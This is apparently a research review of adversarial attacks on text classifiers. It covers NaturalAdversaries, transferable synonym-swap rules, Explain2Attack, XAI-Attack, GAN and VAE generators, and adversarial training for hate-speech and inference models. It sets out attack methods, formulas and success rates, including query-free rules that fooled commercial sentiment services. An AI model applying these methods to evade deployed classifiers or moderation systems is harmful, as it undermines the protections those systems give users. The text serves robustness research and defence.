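Guessing between two labels at random is wrong half the time on average, and on 150 texts its error rate would usually fall between 42% and 58%. On hate speech, BERT did no better than guessing against TextFooler, HotFlip or the LIME version.

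The labels may explain part of the problem. *How Much Hate with #china?* (2022) describes a BERT model, trained on HateXplain, that sorts posts into hateful, offensive and normal with a macro-F1 of 0.68. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the classes.) To get two classes, the study counted offensive posts as not hateful. Gabriel and colleagues don't say how they handled the three labels. If they also counted offensive posts as not hateful, BERT would have failed on every crude insult it recognised as offensive, because their workers had instructions to count insults as harmful.

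Hate speech classifiers often perform much worse on a dataset they weren't trained on, even without an attack. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) cites a test in which two models lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 on a different set of tweets. *xList-Hate* (2026) attributes such losses to correlations with particular words, differences in how annotators label posts, and uneven coverage of the types of hate. Of these causes, only the correlations with words are the kind of weakness that NaturalAdversaries is designed to find.

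Training the same architecture on data like the test can show whether the test is hard or the classifier is unsuitable. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) did this. HerBERT, a Polish BERT model, labelled 76.4% of posts correctly after training on misogyny data, and the same architectures did considerably worse after training on general harmful language, so the posts themselves were not too difficult for the models. Training a BERT model on DynaHate would provide the same check for NaturalAdversaries.

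On hate speech, the white-box version's rate is 36%, which is 19 points below the LIME version's (interval 8 to 30). Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, so the result doesn't fit the idea that BERT fails equally on everything resembling DynaHate. The white-box texts may have been easier, or fewer of them may have been toxic. A classifier that labels nearly everything "harmless" has an error rate close to the share of toxic texts, so we can't tell which explanation is right without knowing that share.

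### Three labels against two

Mismatched labels are another problem with the inference results. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence and has two labels, for whether the sentence contains the answer ("entailment") or not ("not entailment"). ANLI and the workers used three labels. Gabriel and colleagues don't state how they converted one set into the other.

The obvious rule is to merge contradiction and neutral into "not entailment". Under that rule, if a third of the examples were entailed pairs, a BERT model that always returned "not entailment" would be wrong 33% of the time, less often than any of the four rates in the table. A model that always returned "entailment" would be wrong 67% of the time. The observed rates of 38% to 46% lie between these two, so a classifier that ignored the text could produce them.

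We should also expect some failures because the task has changed. A model trained on QNLI has learned to match questions with answers, but the generated hypotheses are statements, such as "Kobo Town is based in Canada", rather than questions the passage could answer. An error on this pair may not reflect any weakness that matters in the model's normal use.

### The same training data, another architecture

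Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, isolated the effect of architecture much more carefully. They trained 63 classifiers, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and older kinds of network, on the same film reviews and again on the same news items. They attacked each classifier by swapping words for synonyms, then tested 500 of the examples that fooled it on the others. Their transfer rate therefore covers only texts that fooled the original target.

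They also corrected for classifiers that are easy to fool. For each design, they trained two copies from different random starting values, attacked one and tested the examples on the other. This gave a base rate for transfer between classifiers that differ only in their random start. In their illustration, classifier B is a better match for classifier C than classifier A is, even though C's examples fool A 70% of the time and B only 50%. A's base rate is 90% and B's is 60%, so the examples fall 20 points below the base rate for A and 10 points below it for B.

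The table gives the average loss, in percentage points below the base rate, when only one feature of the classifier changed. PWWS swaps words greedily, one at a time, and the other attack evolves a population of edited texts.

| What differed | News, greedy | News, evolved | Films, greedy | Films, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
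| Word embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The four features ranked in the same order in every column, with tokenisation (whether the classifier reads characters, pieces of words or whole words) mattering most. The size of their effects depended heavily on the attack. With the evolved attack, no feature lowered the result by more than 5 points.

In the news data, 35.7% of the greedy attack's examples against BERT and its relatives also fooled LSTM networks, but only 19.0% of its examples against LSTMs fooled the BERT models. Yuan and colleagues found that the BERT models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few keywords affects them less. Within the BERT family, 39.6% of successful examples transferred from one model to another.

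That last figure can be used to estimate transfer in NaturalAdversaries, since RoBERTa and BERT belong to the same family. The LIME version fooled RoBERTa with 30% of its hate speech texts. If 40% of those had also fooled BERT, they would make up 12% of all the texts, far short of the 55% that BERT got wrong. The estimate is rough because the tasks and attacks differ, but it again suggests that most of BERT's errors had another source.

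### Rules that work without access

Yuan and colleagues then looked for synonym swaps that would work on almost any classifier. They used an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several models, and measured how each swap changed its logits across the training texts. The score of a rule that replaces word w with ŵ in texts of class z is the average of

[g(x; z) − g(x̂; z)] + Σ [g(x̂; z′) − g(x; z′)],

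where x is a text containing w, x̂ is the same text with ŵ in its place, g is the ensemble's logit for a class, and the sum runs over every class z′ other than z. A high score means that the swap moves the ensemble away from the correct class and towards the others.

Applying the best rules to new texts required no queries to the classifier under attack. With up to 30% of the words open to change, the rules fooled the 63 classifiers on 69.0% of news items, compared with 69.1% for the greedy attack, which needed an average of 176 queries per text. On film reviews, the rules succeeded 87.7% of the time and the greedy attack 92.0%. The rules fooled BERT less often, on 33.0% of news items and 58.3% of reviews. A separate set of rules for SNLI fooled three inference classifiers outside the original pool on 68% to 74% of pairs, about as often as TextFooler did with about 24 queries per pair.

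Many of these weaknesses come from the training data. Yuan and colleagues made a second set of rules without using a classifier, relying only on word counts to measure how strongly each word is associated with each label. These rules fooled the classifiers on 39.6% of news items and 79.0% of film reviews. In the film reviews, "flaws" is associated with positive reviews and "flaw" with negative ones. Networks with very different designs can learn this accidental pattern if they all train on the same reviews.

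The examples are often unnatural, however. In one news item that fooled all 63 classifiers, the rules had changed "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush". Readers would still recognise the topic, so the true label is still correct, but they would notice that something was wrong. The results show that word-level weaknesses transfer between architectures, but leave open whether fluent new texts transfer equally well.

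Newer tests suggest that the fixed rules are weaker than the original figures imply. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the rules under a tighter limit on edits. The rules fooled BERT on 38.0% of film review sentences and 22.4% of news items. They also fooled Alibaba's commercial sentiment service on 9.8% of reviews and Google's on 18.6%. The commercial services were presumably trained on different data from the researchers' own, so these low rates are consistent with shared data causing much of the transfer.

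But Liu and colleagues' attack fooled the same two services on 64.1% and 75.3% of reviews. It searches for a different set of edits for each text, using four substitute classifiers with varying weights, then submits its ten most promising versions and counts the text as a success if any of them succeeds. The rates cover only texts that the service labelled correctly before the attack, which removes the uncertainty about unaltered text that affects NaturalAdversaries. The test used 100 business reviews per service, so the figures are imprecise, but the difference from the fixed rules is far too large to be due to chance.

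Training a classifier on different data therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safe from word swaps. Liu and colleagues also replaced their chosen weights with random ones, which lowered success on news items only from 58.8% to 57.3%. Leaving out the step that selects the most promising versions lowered it to 58.4%. Neither refinement explains much of the lead over the rules, which probably comes from searching within each text, where the surrounding words affect what a swap does.

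### Word scores from a substitute

NaturalAdversaries depends more on attributions than on transferable sentences. An attacker could compute the attributions on a substitute classifier if the substitute relied on the same words as the target classifier. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this idea with sentiment classifiers.

Their method trains two networks together on a substitute dataset. One network, the selector, picks k words from each text, and the other has to predict the label from those words alone. Training adjusts the selector to maximise

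I(X_S; Y),

the mutual information between the selected words and the label, which measures how much knowing the words reduces uncertainty about the label. The researchers then discard the predicting network. The selector's internal scores for the words of a new text replace TextFooler's deletion scores, and the rest of the attack proceeds as in TextFooler.

For a BERT classifier of long film reviews, the best substitute data came from Yelp, where people review local businesses.

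| Target and data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after TextFooler | Accuracy after Explain2Attack | Queries, TextFooler | Queries, Explain2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, long film reviews | 92.2% | 11.9% | 11.3% | 981 | 874 |
| BERT, film review sentences | 90.0% | 13.6% | 13.3% | 182 | 184 |
| Convolutional network, long film reviews | 87.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 444 | 405 |
| LSTM, long film reviews | 88.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 500 | 441 |

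In all eight combinations of classifier and data, accuracy after the two attacks differed by less than 0.6 points, and Explain2Attack used fewer queries in seven of them. Word scores from another dataset are evidently good enough to guide an attack of this kind.

They are probably less accurate than scores from the target itself, though. The long reviews average 215 words, so skipping the deletion step should save about 215 queries per review. It actually saved 107 for BERT, 60 for the LSTM and 40 for the convolutional network, because Explain2Attack used the rest on extra replacements. Those replacements are a drawback for an attack that aims to sound natural. On average, Explain2Attack changed 22 words in a long review to fool BERT, compared with 18.7 for TextFooler, and it changed more words in the other seven combinations too.

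Hossam and colleagues also report results only for the substitute dataset that worked best for each target, and an attacker without access to the target couldn't know which one to choose. Their attack still uses the target's scores to select synonyms, which can make up for a poor ranking. NaturalAdversaries has no such step, so it couldn't compensate for a substitute's poor choice of tokens.

There is less direct evidence for explanation-guided attacks on modern classifiers. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) claims transfer between architectures based on three edited sentences. BERT misclassified all three, DistilBERT misclassified none, and ELECTRA gave the wrong label with only 50% to 53% confidence.

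### Genuine cues and shortcuts

Whether a token weakness carries over to another domain depends partly on the token. "Terrific" favours a positive label in reviews of films, restaurants and kettles, while "Spielberg" may predict praise in one set of film reviews but won't help classify kettle reviews. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to find shortcuts automatically.

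They first score every token by how much attention BERT pays to it when forming the vector that determines the label, averaged over a whole dataset. Tokens that occur only a few times lose points. The same classifier then processes a second dataset from another domain. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, the researchers rank each token t by

d(t) = I_A(t) − I_B(t),

where I_A and I_B are its importance in the two datasets. Tokens with a large difference matter in dataset A but not in B, which makes them likely shortcuts.

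Some of the suspect words are legitimate but specific to one domain, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews. To remove these, the researchers replace each suspect word with synonyms and measure the change in accuracy. A classifier that has learned what "delicious" means should still classify a review correctly when a synonym replaces it. In one complaint about a container that let bread go stale, changing one "bread" to "loaf" turned BERT's label from negative to positive, so "bread" stayed on the list.

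Three crowd workers then judged whether each remaining word really determined the sentiment of the sentences around it. The table shows the share of the top 50 tokens that the workers confirmed as shortcuts after each step.

| Step | Film review sentences | Yelp | Kitchen products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores only | 2% | 18% | 78% |
| Comparison across datasets | 4% | 30% | 100% |
| Synonym test | 32% | 56% | 100% |

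The confirmed shortcuts for kitchen products include brand names such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". The 2% for film reviews means that workers judged 49 of the 50 most influential tokens to be genuine signs of sentiment.

NaturalAdversaries scores the tokens but does not check which are genuine cues. If its scores resemble those for film reviews, most of the tokens given to the generator are genuine cues, and its best examples would show that a classifier handles them badly in context, as with "far from terrific". Such errors have a good chance of recurring in other domains, because words like "terrific" matter there too. Errors built on "Spielberg" should mostly disappear outside film reviews. Nobody has sorted the influential tokens from NaturalAdversaries this way, although doing so would require only a second dataset and no new human labels.

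The attribution method may matter less in Wang and colleagues' work than in NaturalAdversaries. When they replaced attention with integrated gradients, the share of confirmed shortcuts in the top 50 rose slightly, from 32% to 34% for film reviews and from 56% to 60% for Yelp. Averaging over a dataset can cancel out errors in individual texts, but NaturalAdversaries takes its tokens from one text at a time, so those errors end up in the prompt.

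Comparing datasets can miss a shortcut that exists in both, however. The token scores high in each dataset, so the subtraction cancels the shortcut and the token looks genuine. Names of minority groups could be such shortcuts in hate speech data if posts mentioning them are mostly hateful in each collection. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that classifiers that rely too heavily on such names or on particular slurs may miss hate that people express differently on another platform. The token weakness could then carry over fully between datasets without the comparison flagging it.

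Hiding the confirmed shortcuts during training also did little for performance in other domains when Wang and colleagues tested it. A classifier trained on kitchen product reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on film review sentences, the largest gain of the six pairs tested, while one trained on film reviews dropped from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics. The kitchen classifier already scored 98.2% on electronics, so its difficulty with films has causes that hiding a short list of words doesn't remove.

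When one model performs many tasks, token weaknesses can also carry over from one task to another. *FlipJev* (2026) reports that fixed token strings found on one dataset changed such a model's decisions on an average of 18% of documents from other datasets, each with its own question. Because the model stayed the same, this is evidence of transfer between domains but not between classifiers.

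## Does training on these examples make a classifier more robust?

In adversarial training, researchers add adversarial examples with their true labels to a classifier's training data, hoping that the classifier will stop relying on the tokens that misled it. Gabriel and colleagues tried this on a small scale and concluded that natural examples are often less effective at fooling a classifier but "can be better defenses".

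### Fine-tuning on 150 examples

They fine-tuned the target classifiers on the 150 examples from one attack at a time and tested them on data not used to train the classifiers or the generator. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source of the 150 examples | HateCheck | Change | SNLI-Hard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 55.01 | | 76.95 | |
| TextFooler | 55.59 | +0.58 | 76.82 | −0.13 |
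| HotFlip | 55.92 | +0.91 | 76.98 | +0.03 |
| NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 55.90 | +0.89 | 76.98 | +0.03 |
| NaturalAdversaries, integrated gradients | 56.69 | +1.68 | 76.97 | +0.02 |

Fine-tuning on the adversarial examples had almost no effect on natural language inference. DeBERTa had already trained on roughly 2,900 MNLI pairs for every new example, so a larger set might still help.

The claim about better defences therefore depends on one score, the white-box version's 56.69 on HateCheck. The other scores provide no evidence that naturalness was the reason, since workers found HotFlip's posts far less natural than the LIME version's, yet the two sets of examples helped equally.

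The white-box version's examples also included the fewest posts that had fooled the classifier, about 32 of 150. TextFooler's included about 104 but helped least, perhaps because they fooled the classifier with odd wording that is rare in HateCheck. The white-box posts may also have helped simply because they resembled DynaHate, which was new to a classifier trained on tweets.

A gain of 1.68 points is small for this test. If accuracy rose by the same amount, the classifier got about 63 more of HateCheck's 3,728 cases right. Many of HateCheck's cases are near-copies of each other. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) counts 421 templates that HateCheck fills in identically for seven groups of people, so nine templates could account for all 63 cases.

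Gabriel and colleagues report a single score for each method, with no spread over repeated runs. Fine-tuning the same model on the same data can give different results when only the random seed changes. In an extreme case from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small chat model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. That experiment measured something quite different, so we can't use it to estimate how much HateCheck scores vary, but it shows why one run isn't enough.

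The classifier may also have become more likely to flag any text, hateful or harmless. This can raise its macro-F1 even if it is no better at telling the two apart. Suppose a classifier is tested on 200 hateful and 100 harmless texts, and flags 100 of the hateful ones and 30 of the harmless ones. Its macro-F1 is 56.2. If it instead flags 120 and 40, both rates rise by 10 percentage points and its macro-F1 rises to 58.3.

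This effect could occur on HateCheck because at least 61% of its cases are hateful, judging by the template counts. The 150 examples could have caused it if most of them were toxic, which is plausible because one worker's vote was enough to label a text toxic. Separate scores for the hateful and harmless cases would show whether this happened.

The most important missing control is fine-tuning on 150 ordinary DynaHate posts with the same mix of labels. If those posts also raised the score to about 56.7, the gain would come from the new kind of text rather than from the attack. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that natural examples may address a classifier's weaknesses "with minimal need for manual annotation". The ordinary posts would need even less annotation because they already have labels, while each generated example took three judgements.

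### Starting from the classifier's mistakes

*XAI-Attack* (Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues, 2024) tested adversarial training on a larger scale. Its attack also uses LIME or SHAP, but it doesn't generate new texts. It takes its tokens from texts that the classifier got wrong, unlike NaturalAdversaries, which uses correctly labelled texts.

The attack needs labelled texts that the classifier hasn't trained on. When the classifier mislabels one, LIME or SHAP scores its words, and the attack keeps the word that points most strongly to the wrong class. In film reviews, one such word is "like", which signals praise when someone likes a film but not when a film is like another one.

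Some of these words do signal a class and misled the classifier only in an unusual sentence. "Enjoy" usually indicates a positive review, but not in a sentence about who might enjoy the film. Training a classifier to ignore the word could do more harm than good, so Bayer and colleagues offer two optional filters.

The count filter discards a word if inserting it changes the classifier's output on more than 30% of a class's texts. The indicator filter also runs the attribution method on texts the classifier labelled correctly, and discards a word if it explains more than 1% of the correct decisions for the class it points to.

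The attack then adds each remaining word to the front of texts that the classifier labels correctly and keeps the altered texts that the classifier mislabels. This requires only the classifier's final label. One altered text is a scathing review that begins "enjoy not only unfunny", which the classifier labels positive. In another example, adding the letter "q" makes the classifier label a sentence as the answer to a question.

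XAI-Attack is a useful comparison because its texts don't read naturally. If training on them improves robustness, fluent text isn't necessary for that purpose.

### Do the labels survive the inserted word?

Inserting a word can change the true label, as swapping in a synonym can. Adding "enjoy" to a review that says only that the film "could have been worse" makes it arguably positive. Putting "Java" in front of a general programming question can turn it into a duplicate of a question about Java.

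To find out how often this happens, Bayer and colleagues had two people label 100 original and 100 adversarial texts for each task. The adversarial texts came from LIME with the indicator filter and targeted DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They also tested these texts on three other classifiers trained on the same data, including another DistilBERT. The table shows how often people and classifiers agreed with the dataset's label. SST-2 contains film review sentences, QQP asks whether two questions are duplicates, and RTE is a small inference dataset. MNLI has two test sets, one from the same kinds of sources as its training data (matched) and one from different kinds.

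| Task | People, original texts | People, adversarial texts | Second DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.9% | 75.3% | 19.4% | 34.2% | 61.8% |
| QQP | 85.5% | 73.4% | 33.0% | 47.7% | 76.5% |
| QNLI | 89.9% | 78.4% | 38.6% | 60.9% | 69.6% |
| RTE | 91.5% | 96.0% | 61.4% | 68.8% | 42.9% |
| MNLI, matched | 79.8% | 78.3% | 26.7% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 76.3% | 83.3% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 60.6% |

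Bayer and colleagues call the results for original and adversarial texts very similar, which is true for RTE and MNLI. On the other three tasks, agreement was about 12 points lower for the adversarial texts, slightly more than chance would usually produce with 100 texts. Some inserted words evidently changed the label even after filtering, and training on those texts would teach the classifier wrong answers.

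The examples transferred well in most cases. On SST-2, people agreed with 75.3% of the labels, while the second DistilBERT's predictions matched 19.4% and BERT's matched 34.2%. All the classifiers were trained on the same data, which may explain much of the transfer, as in the tests by Yuan and colleagues.

Two of the results don't show transfer. RoBERTa agreed with the labels on QQP slightly more often than people did. On RTE, the second DistilBERT scored 61.4%, which is no worse than the 58.8% a DistilBERT scored on ordinary RTE texts in another of the paper's experiments.

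### What XAI-Attack training improved

Bayer and colleagues tested the retrained classifiers on Adversarial GLUE, a benchmark of human-checked adversarial examples for the same tasks. They trained DistilBERT on the standard training and development data, with or without examples from an attack. For comparison, they also trained it with examples from BAE and the similar BERT-Attack. The last column is the average change from training without adversarial examples.

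| Added examples | SST-2 | RTE | QQP | QNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 58.0% | 55.1% | 59.5% | 36.4% | 29.0% | |
| XAI-Attack, LIME, no filter | 45.9% | 80.2% | 78.2% | 65.5% | 57.9% | 38.3% | +15.9 |
| XAI-Attack, LIME, indicator filter | 45.3% | 64.2% | 73.1% | 62.8% | 58.7% | 43.8% | +12.9 |
| BAE | 44.6% | 54.3% | 74.4% | 56.8% | 48.8% | 38.3% | +7.8 |
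| BERT-Attack | 42.6% | 55.6% | 61.5% | 63.5% | 49.6% | 41.4% | +7.3 |
| XAI-Attack, SHAP, no filter | 39.2% | 46.9% | 56.4% | 50.7% | 37.2% | 30.9% | −1.5 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 23 points comes from QQP without a filter. The QQP scores are all multiples of 1/78, so the test set apparently had only 78 question pairs, and a 23-point gain is 18 pairs. Training on BAE's examples, which are made without an explanation method, gained 15 pairs, three fewer than training on XAI-Attack's.

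The method's average lead across the tasks is more convincing, and much of it comes from RTE, where the examples from BAE and BERT-Attack lowered accuracy. But its RTE accuracy varied widely, from 80.2% without a filter to 64.2% with the indicator filter and 51.6% with the count filter. Repeated runs would show how much of that variation the filters caused.

The comparison between LIME and SHAP is particularly relevant to NaturalAdversaries. Without a filter, the words LIME chose raised accuracy by an average of 15.9 points, while the words SHAP chose lowered it slightly. Bayer and colleagues found that SHAP's words had little to do with the meaning of the labels. If repeated runs confirm the gap, the choice of words matters a great deal for training, and a badly chosen attribution method could make the training useless.

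The test results may overstate how much robustness training on any of these attacks adds. Adversarial GLUE consists of texts designed to mislead classifiers, so training on altered text could improve scores on it without helping on ordinary writing. XAI-Attack also built its training examples from GLUE's development data. If some benchmark examples are altered versions of the same texts, the classifier had already been trained on the originals, and the prefixed copies gave it more chances to memorise them.

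Training on XAI-Attack's examples lowered accuracy on the ordinary versions of four tasks by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Bayer and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that also work on the validation data. For example, putting "strain" in front of positive film reviews made DistilBERT label 1,511 of them negative, because the word occurs in 70 negative training texts and only 36 positive ones. All three validation texts with "strain" are also negative, so dropping the shortcut can only lower a classifier's accuracy on them or leave it unchanged.

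The *XAI-Attack* repository from PEASEC, the research group behind the method, links to the examples from seven settings, so other researchers could repeat the training with several random seeds without running the attacks again. Bayer and colleagues suggest having a generative model write texts around the misleading words. This would combine their way of choosing words with a generator like the one in NaturalAdversaries.

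### Putting the same words under both labels

A word that occurs equally often with every label can't help a classifier predict the label. One way to achieve this balance is to train on counterfactuals, which are texts edited so that their true label changes. *COFFEQA* (2026) describes how early work relied on people to write counterfactuals, later work trained models to make the edits, and recent work prompts large language models.

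Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, applied this to shortcuts in SNLI. He found them by scoring every two-word phrase w for every label l:

score(w, l) = log(count(w, l)) · log(P(l | w) / P(l)).

The first factor is higher for phrases that often occur with the label, and the second is higher for phrases that make the label more likely. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction, and scores 8.3. "In the" occurs with contradictions far more often than "Nobody is" but hardly predicts them, so it scores about 2.4.

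GPT-5 mini then edited the premise of pairs containing these phrases to change the label, and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" followed from a premise about boys on a trampoline. The model moved the trampoline indoors, so that the new premise contradicted the hypothesis. Two language models checked each new pair, and Román Jaimes kept only the pairs that both accepted. After these edits, "Nobody is" predicted contradiction only half the time.

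NaturalAdversaries attempts something similar with its reversed label. But leaving the hypothesis unchanged guarantees that the misleading words stay in, and the check removes many pairs whose label didn't change.

Román Jaimes fine-tuned a small ELECTRA classifier on 14,631 original pairs and their counterfactuals, then measured consistency, the share of cases in which the classifier labels both the original and its counterfactual correctly.

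| Training | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI | Consistency on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Then originals and counterfactuals | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Then the same, mixed with ordinary SNLI | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Training only on the originals and counterfactuals lowered performance on ordinary data by 5.3 points. Mixing in an equal number of randomly chosen SNLI pairs, redrawn on each pass through the data, recovered most of the loss without lowering consistency. Gabriel and colleagues don't report how their fine-tuned classifiers did on ordinary tweets or MNLI, so a similar loss could have gone unnoticed.

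The same language models made and checked both the training and the test counterfactuals, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to those models' output as well as the intended distinction. The 81.0% may partly reflect those patterns, and the classifier wasn't tested on counterfactuals from another source.

In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got worse results when they doubled the training data of a multilingual BERT classifier with counterfactuals that three large language models wrote by replacing important words. They tested the classifier on counterfactuals based on human edits. For inference in English, they trained it on English alone and, separately, on six languages.

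Accuracy on the ordinary English test set rose in all six combinations of training data and language model. Accuracy on the human-written counterfactuals fell in five and stayed the same in one, so the classifiers did not get better at handling new edits. With Gemma 3's counterfactuals and English training data, for instance, ordinary accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.7%, while accuracy on the human-written counterfactuals fell from 38% to 34%.

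The evidence is limited, though. All the scores on human-written counterfactuals are multiples of 2%, which suggests only about 50 texts per language, and each classifier was trained only once. Topic classification also showed the opposite result, as accuracy on the human-written English counterfactuals rose in all six combinations.

Wang and colleagues blame imperfect counterfactuals. A language model often edits a text too little to change its true label, but the text is still added to the training data with the new label. *Macro* (2026) found that adding counterfactuals from simple prompting lowered a classifier's accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2% on two datasets, while adding those from its own method, which trains the generator to write better ones, raised accuracy on both.

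In NaturalAdversaries, people labelled every example, which should prevent most errors of this kind. Having people label thousands of examples would be expensive.

### Model-written text against ordinary text

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, ran a control that NaturalAdversaries lacks, and at a larger scale. They trained a Llama 2 model on MNLI to write new inference pairs for a requested label, much like the second stage of NaturalAdversaries but without the influential tokens. They then fine-tuned classifiers on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 of these pairs, or on the same number of ordinary MNLI pairs.

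For classifiers with little earlier training, the model-written pairs improved accuracy on MNLI about as much as ordinary pairs, provided there were enough of them. Neither kind helped much once a classifier was well trained.

The test outside this domain was HANS, which targets misleading similarities between sentences. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer thanked the judge", although both use the same words. In most settings, ordinary pairs helped more on HANS than model-written ones, or did less harm. The model-written pairs didn't consistently strengthen the shortcut, although Zhang and Pavlick had expected them to.

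These pairs weren't adversarial, so examples aimed at a known weakness might do better. But the results show that a gain over no fine-tuning is weak evidence, because ordinary data can produce the same gain or a larger one. Detecting this requires a comparison with an equal amount of ordinary data.

Model-written text can help classifiers detect hate speech if the training set is large. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write short monologues in which invented characters express positive or negative views about 34 groups of people. A text counted as hateful if at least four of six language models and moderation tools labelled it hateful. The final training set has 67,452 texts, about 450 times as many as Gabriel and colleagues used.

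Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on this set raised its average F1 on four outside benchmarks from 70.7% to 78.4%. The baseline is the same model before fine-tuning, so the gain includes whatever it would have learned from any good set of hate speech data.

The benchmarks aren't fully independent of the training set either. Zhang and colleagues chose the panel's voting threshold using HateXplain, one of the four benchmarks. Another, HateBenchSet, consists of model-written texts about the same 34 groups.

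The texts were fairly natural. Human raters gave them an average of 4.06 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for human-written posts from HateXplain, and classified 59% as written by a person. Zhang and colleagues balanced the labels within each group, so texts about Muslims, for example, are as often harmless as hateful. A group's name therefore gives a classifier trained on these texts little evidence of hate. But their method didn't involve searching for a classifier's mistakes or for influential tokens.

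## How else can attributions and generators be combined?

NaturalAdversaries, Explain2Attack and XAI-Attack all start from word scores, but only NaturalAdversaries uses a generator to write a new text. Other researchers also use generators, but their designs differ in what represents the classifier, what kind of generator writes the text, and whether the classifier guides the writing.

### Searching for a sentence that changes the label

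A generator can find a classifier's errors without attributions if something else steers it towards them. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. In a GAN, one network turns random numbers into artificial data and a second is trained to distinguish this from real data, which pushes the first to produce more realistic data.

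Their generator G turns a list of 100 numbers, z, into a sentence. Another network, the inverter I, estimates the numbers for an existing sentence. Similar lists should produce similar sentences, so the attack looks near the numbers for the original sentence x:

x* = G(z*), where z* is the z closest to I(x) for which f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

Here f is the classifier's label. The simpler of two search methods tries 100 random lists close to I(x), then 100 more at each step of 0.01 outward, until a sentence generated from one of them gets a different label. This method needs only the classifier's labels, so it suits the label-only setting that Saxena described for social media, but it takes many queries. For the most accurate of three inference classifiers, the successful sentences were on average 0.26 from I(x), which at these settings means about 26 rounds and 2,600 queries. The second method was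 about four times as fast.

Like the definition used for perturbation attacks, the formula leaves out the true label. Zhao and colleagues assumed that a small enough move would preserve the label. In one SNLI pair, the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog" contradicts the premise that a man in jean shorts is grilling. The search fooled the weakest classifier with "The man is walking by the dog", but had to move as far as "A man is winning a race" to fool the strongest.

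A pilot study of 20 pairs, with four responses to each question, suggests that the assumption gets less safe as classifiers improve. For the weaker of two classifiers, people rated the new hypotheses grammatical 86% of the time and similar to the originals 81% of the time. For the stronger one, the figures were 78% and 58%. The study didn't collect true labels for the new pairs.

Unlike a token list, the search works for anything a program can check. Zhao and colleagues also looked for sentences with two verbs whose German translation had only one. They found that Google's translation system, as of October 2017, dropped "eating" from "People sitting in a living room eating".

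### Training a generator against the classifier

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2020) moves the search into the generator's training. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a text into a list of numbers z and learns to rebuild the text from z and a class label. After training, the VAE can write a new film review from a random z and a requested class, with no seed text.

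Training minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_VAE + φ · L_adv + L_disc.

L_VAE falls as the rebuilt texts get closer to the originals, and keeps z close to a standard distribution. L_adv is −log P(wrong class), where P comes from the target classifier, so it falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. The number φ sets the weight of L_adv. L_disc comes from one extra network per class, a discriminator, which learns to tell generated texts from real texts of that class, while the generator has to make that difficult.

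This attack is white-box during training because L_adv needs the classifier's gradients. After training, it makes no queries and takes about 0.014 seconds per text.

| Reviews | Discriminators | Fooled the classifier | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Short | No | 94.1% | 15% |
| Long | Yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| Long | No | 94.3% | 12% |

The third column compares the classifier's output with the requested class. For the last column, Ren and colleagues checked 100 texts per setting by hand. A text is valid only if people put it in the requested class and the classifier doesn't. Without discriminators, the generator could easily lower its loss by putting words like "bad" into a supposedly positive review. Both the classifier and people then labeled the review negative, so the 94% success rate, which was measured without human labels, was almost useless as a measure of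 how many texts were valid.

Even 75% is far above NaturalAdversaries' 21% to 31%, but the figures don't show which method is better because the target here was a small convolutional network for sentiment. Ren and colleagues also tested the same VAE without the adversarial loss, a baseline that NaturalAdversaries lacks. This baseline fooled the classifier with only 10.3% of short reviews and 20.1% of long ones, so most of the errors come from the attack rather than from the classifier's general trouble with generated text.

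Whether the texts read naturally is more doubtful. Ren and colleagues describe changing "read the novel" to "love the book" as a fluent edit, but the edited text begins, ungrammatically, "I love the book some years ago". They report a perplexity of 2.79 for short reviews, calculated with a formula that leaves out the exponential. Assuming natural logarithms, the standard perplexity would be about 16, and the 7.32 they report without discriminators would be about 1,500.

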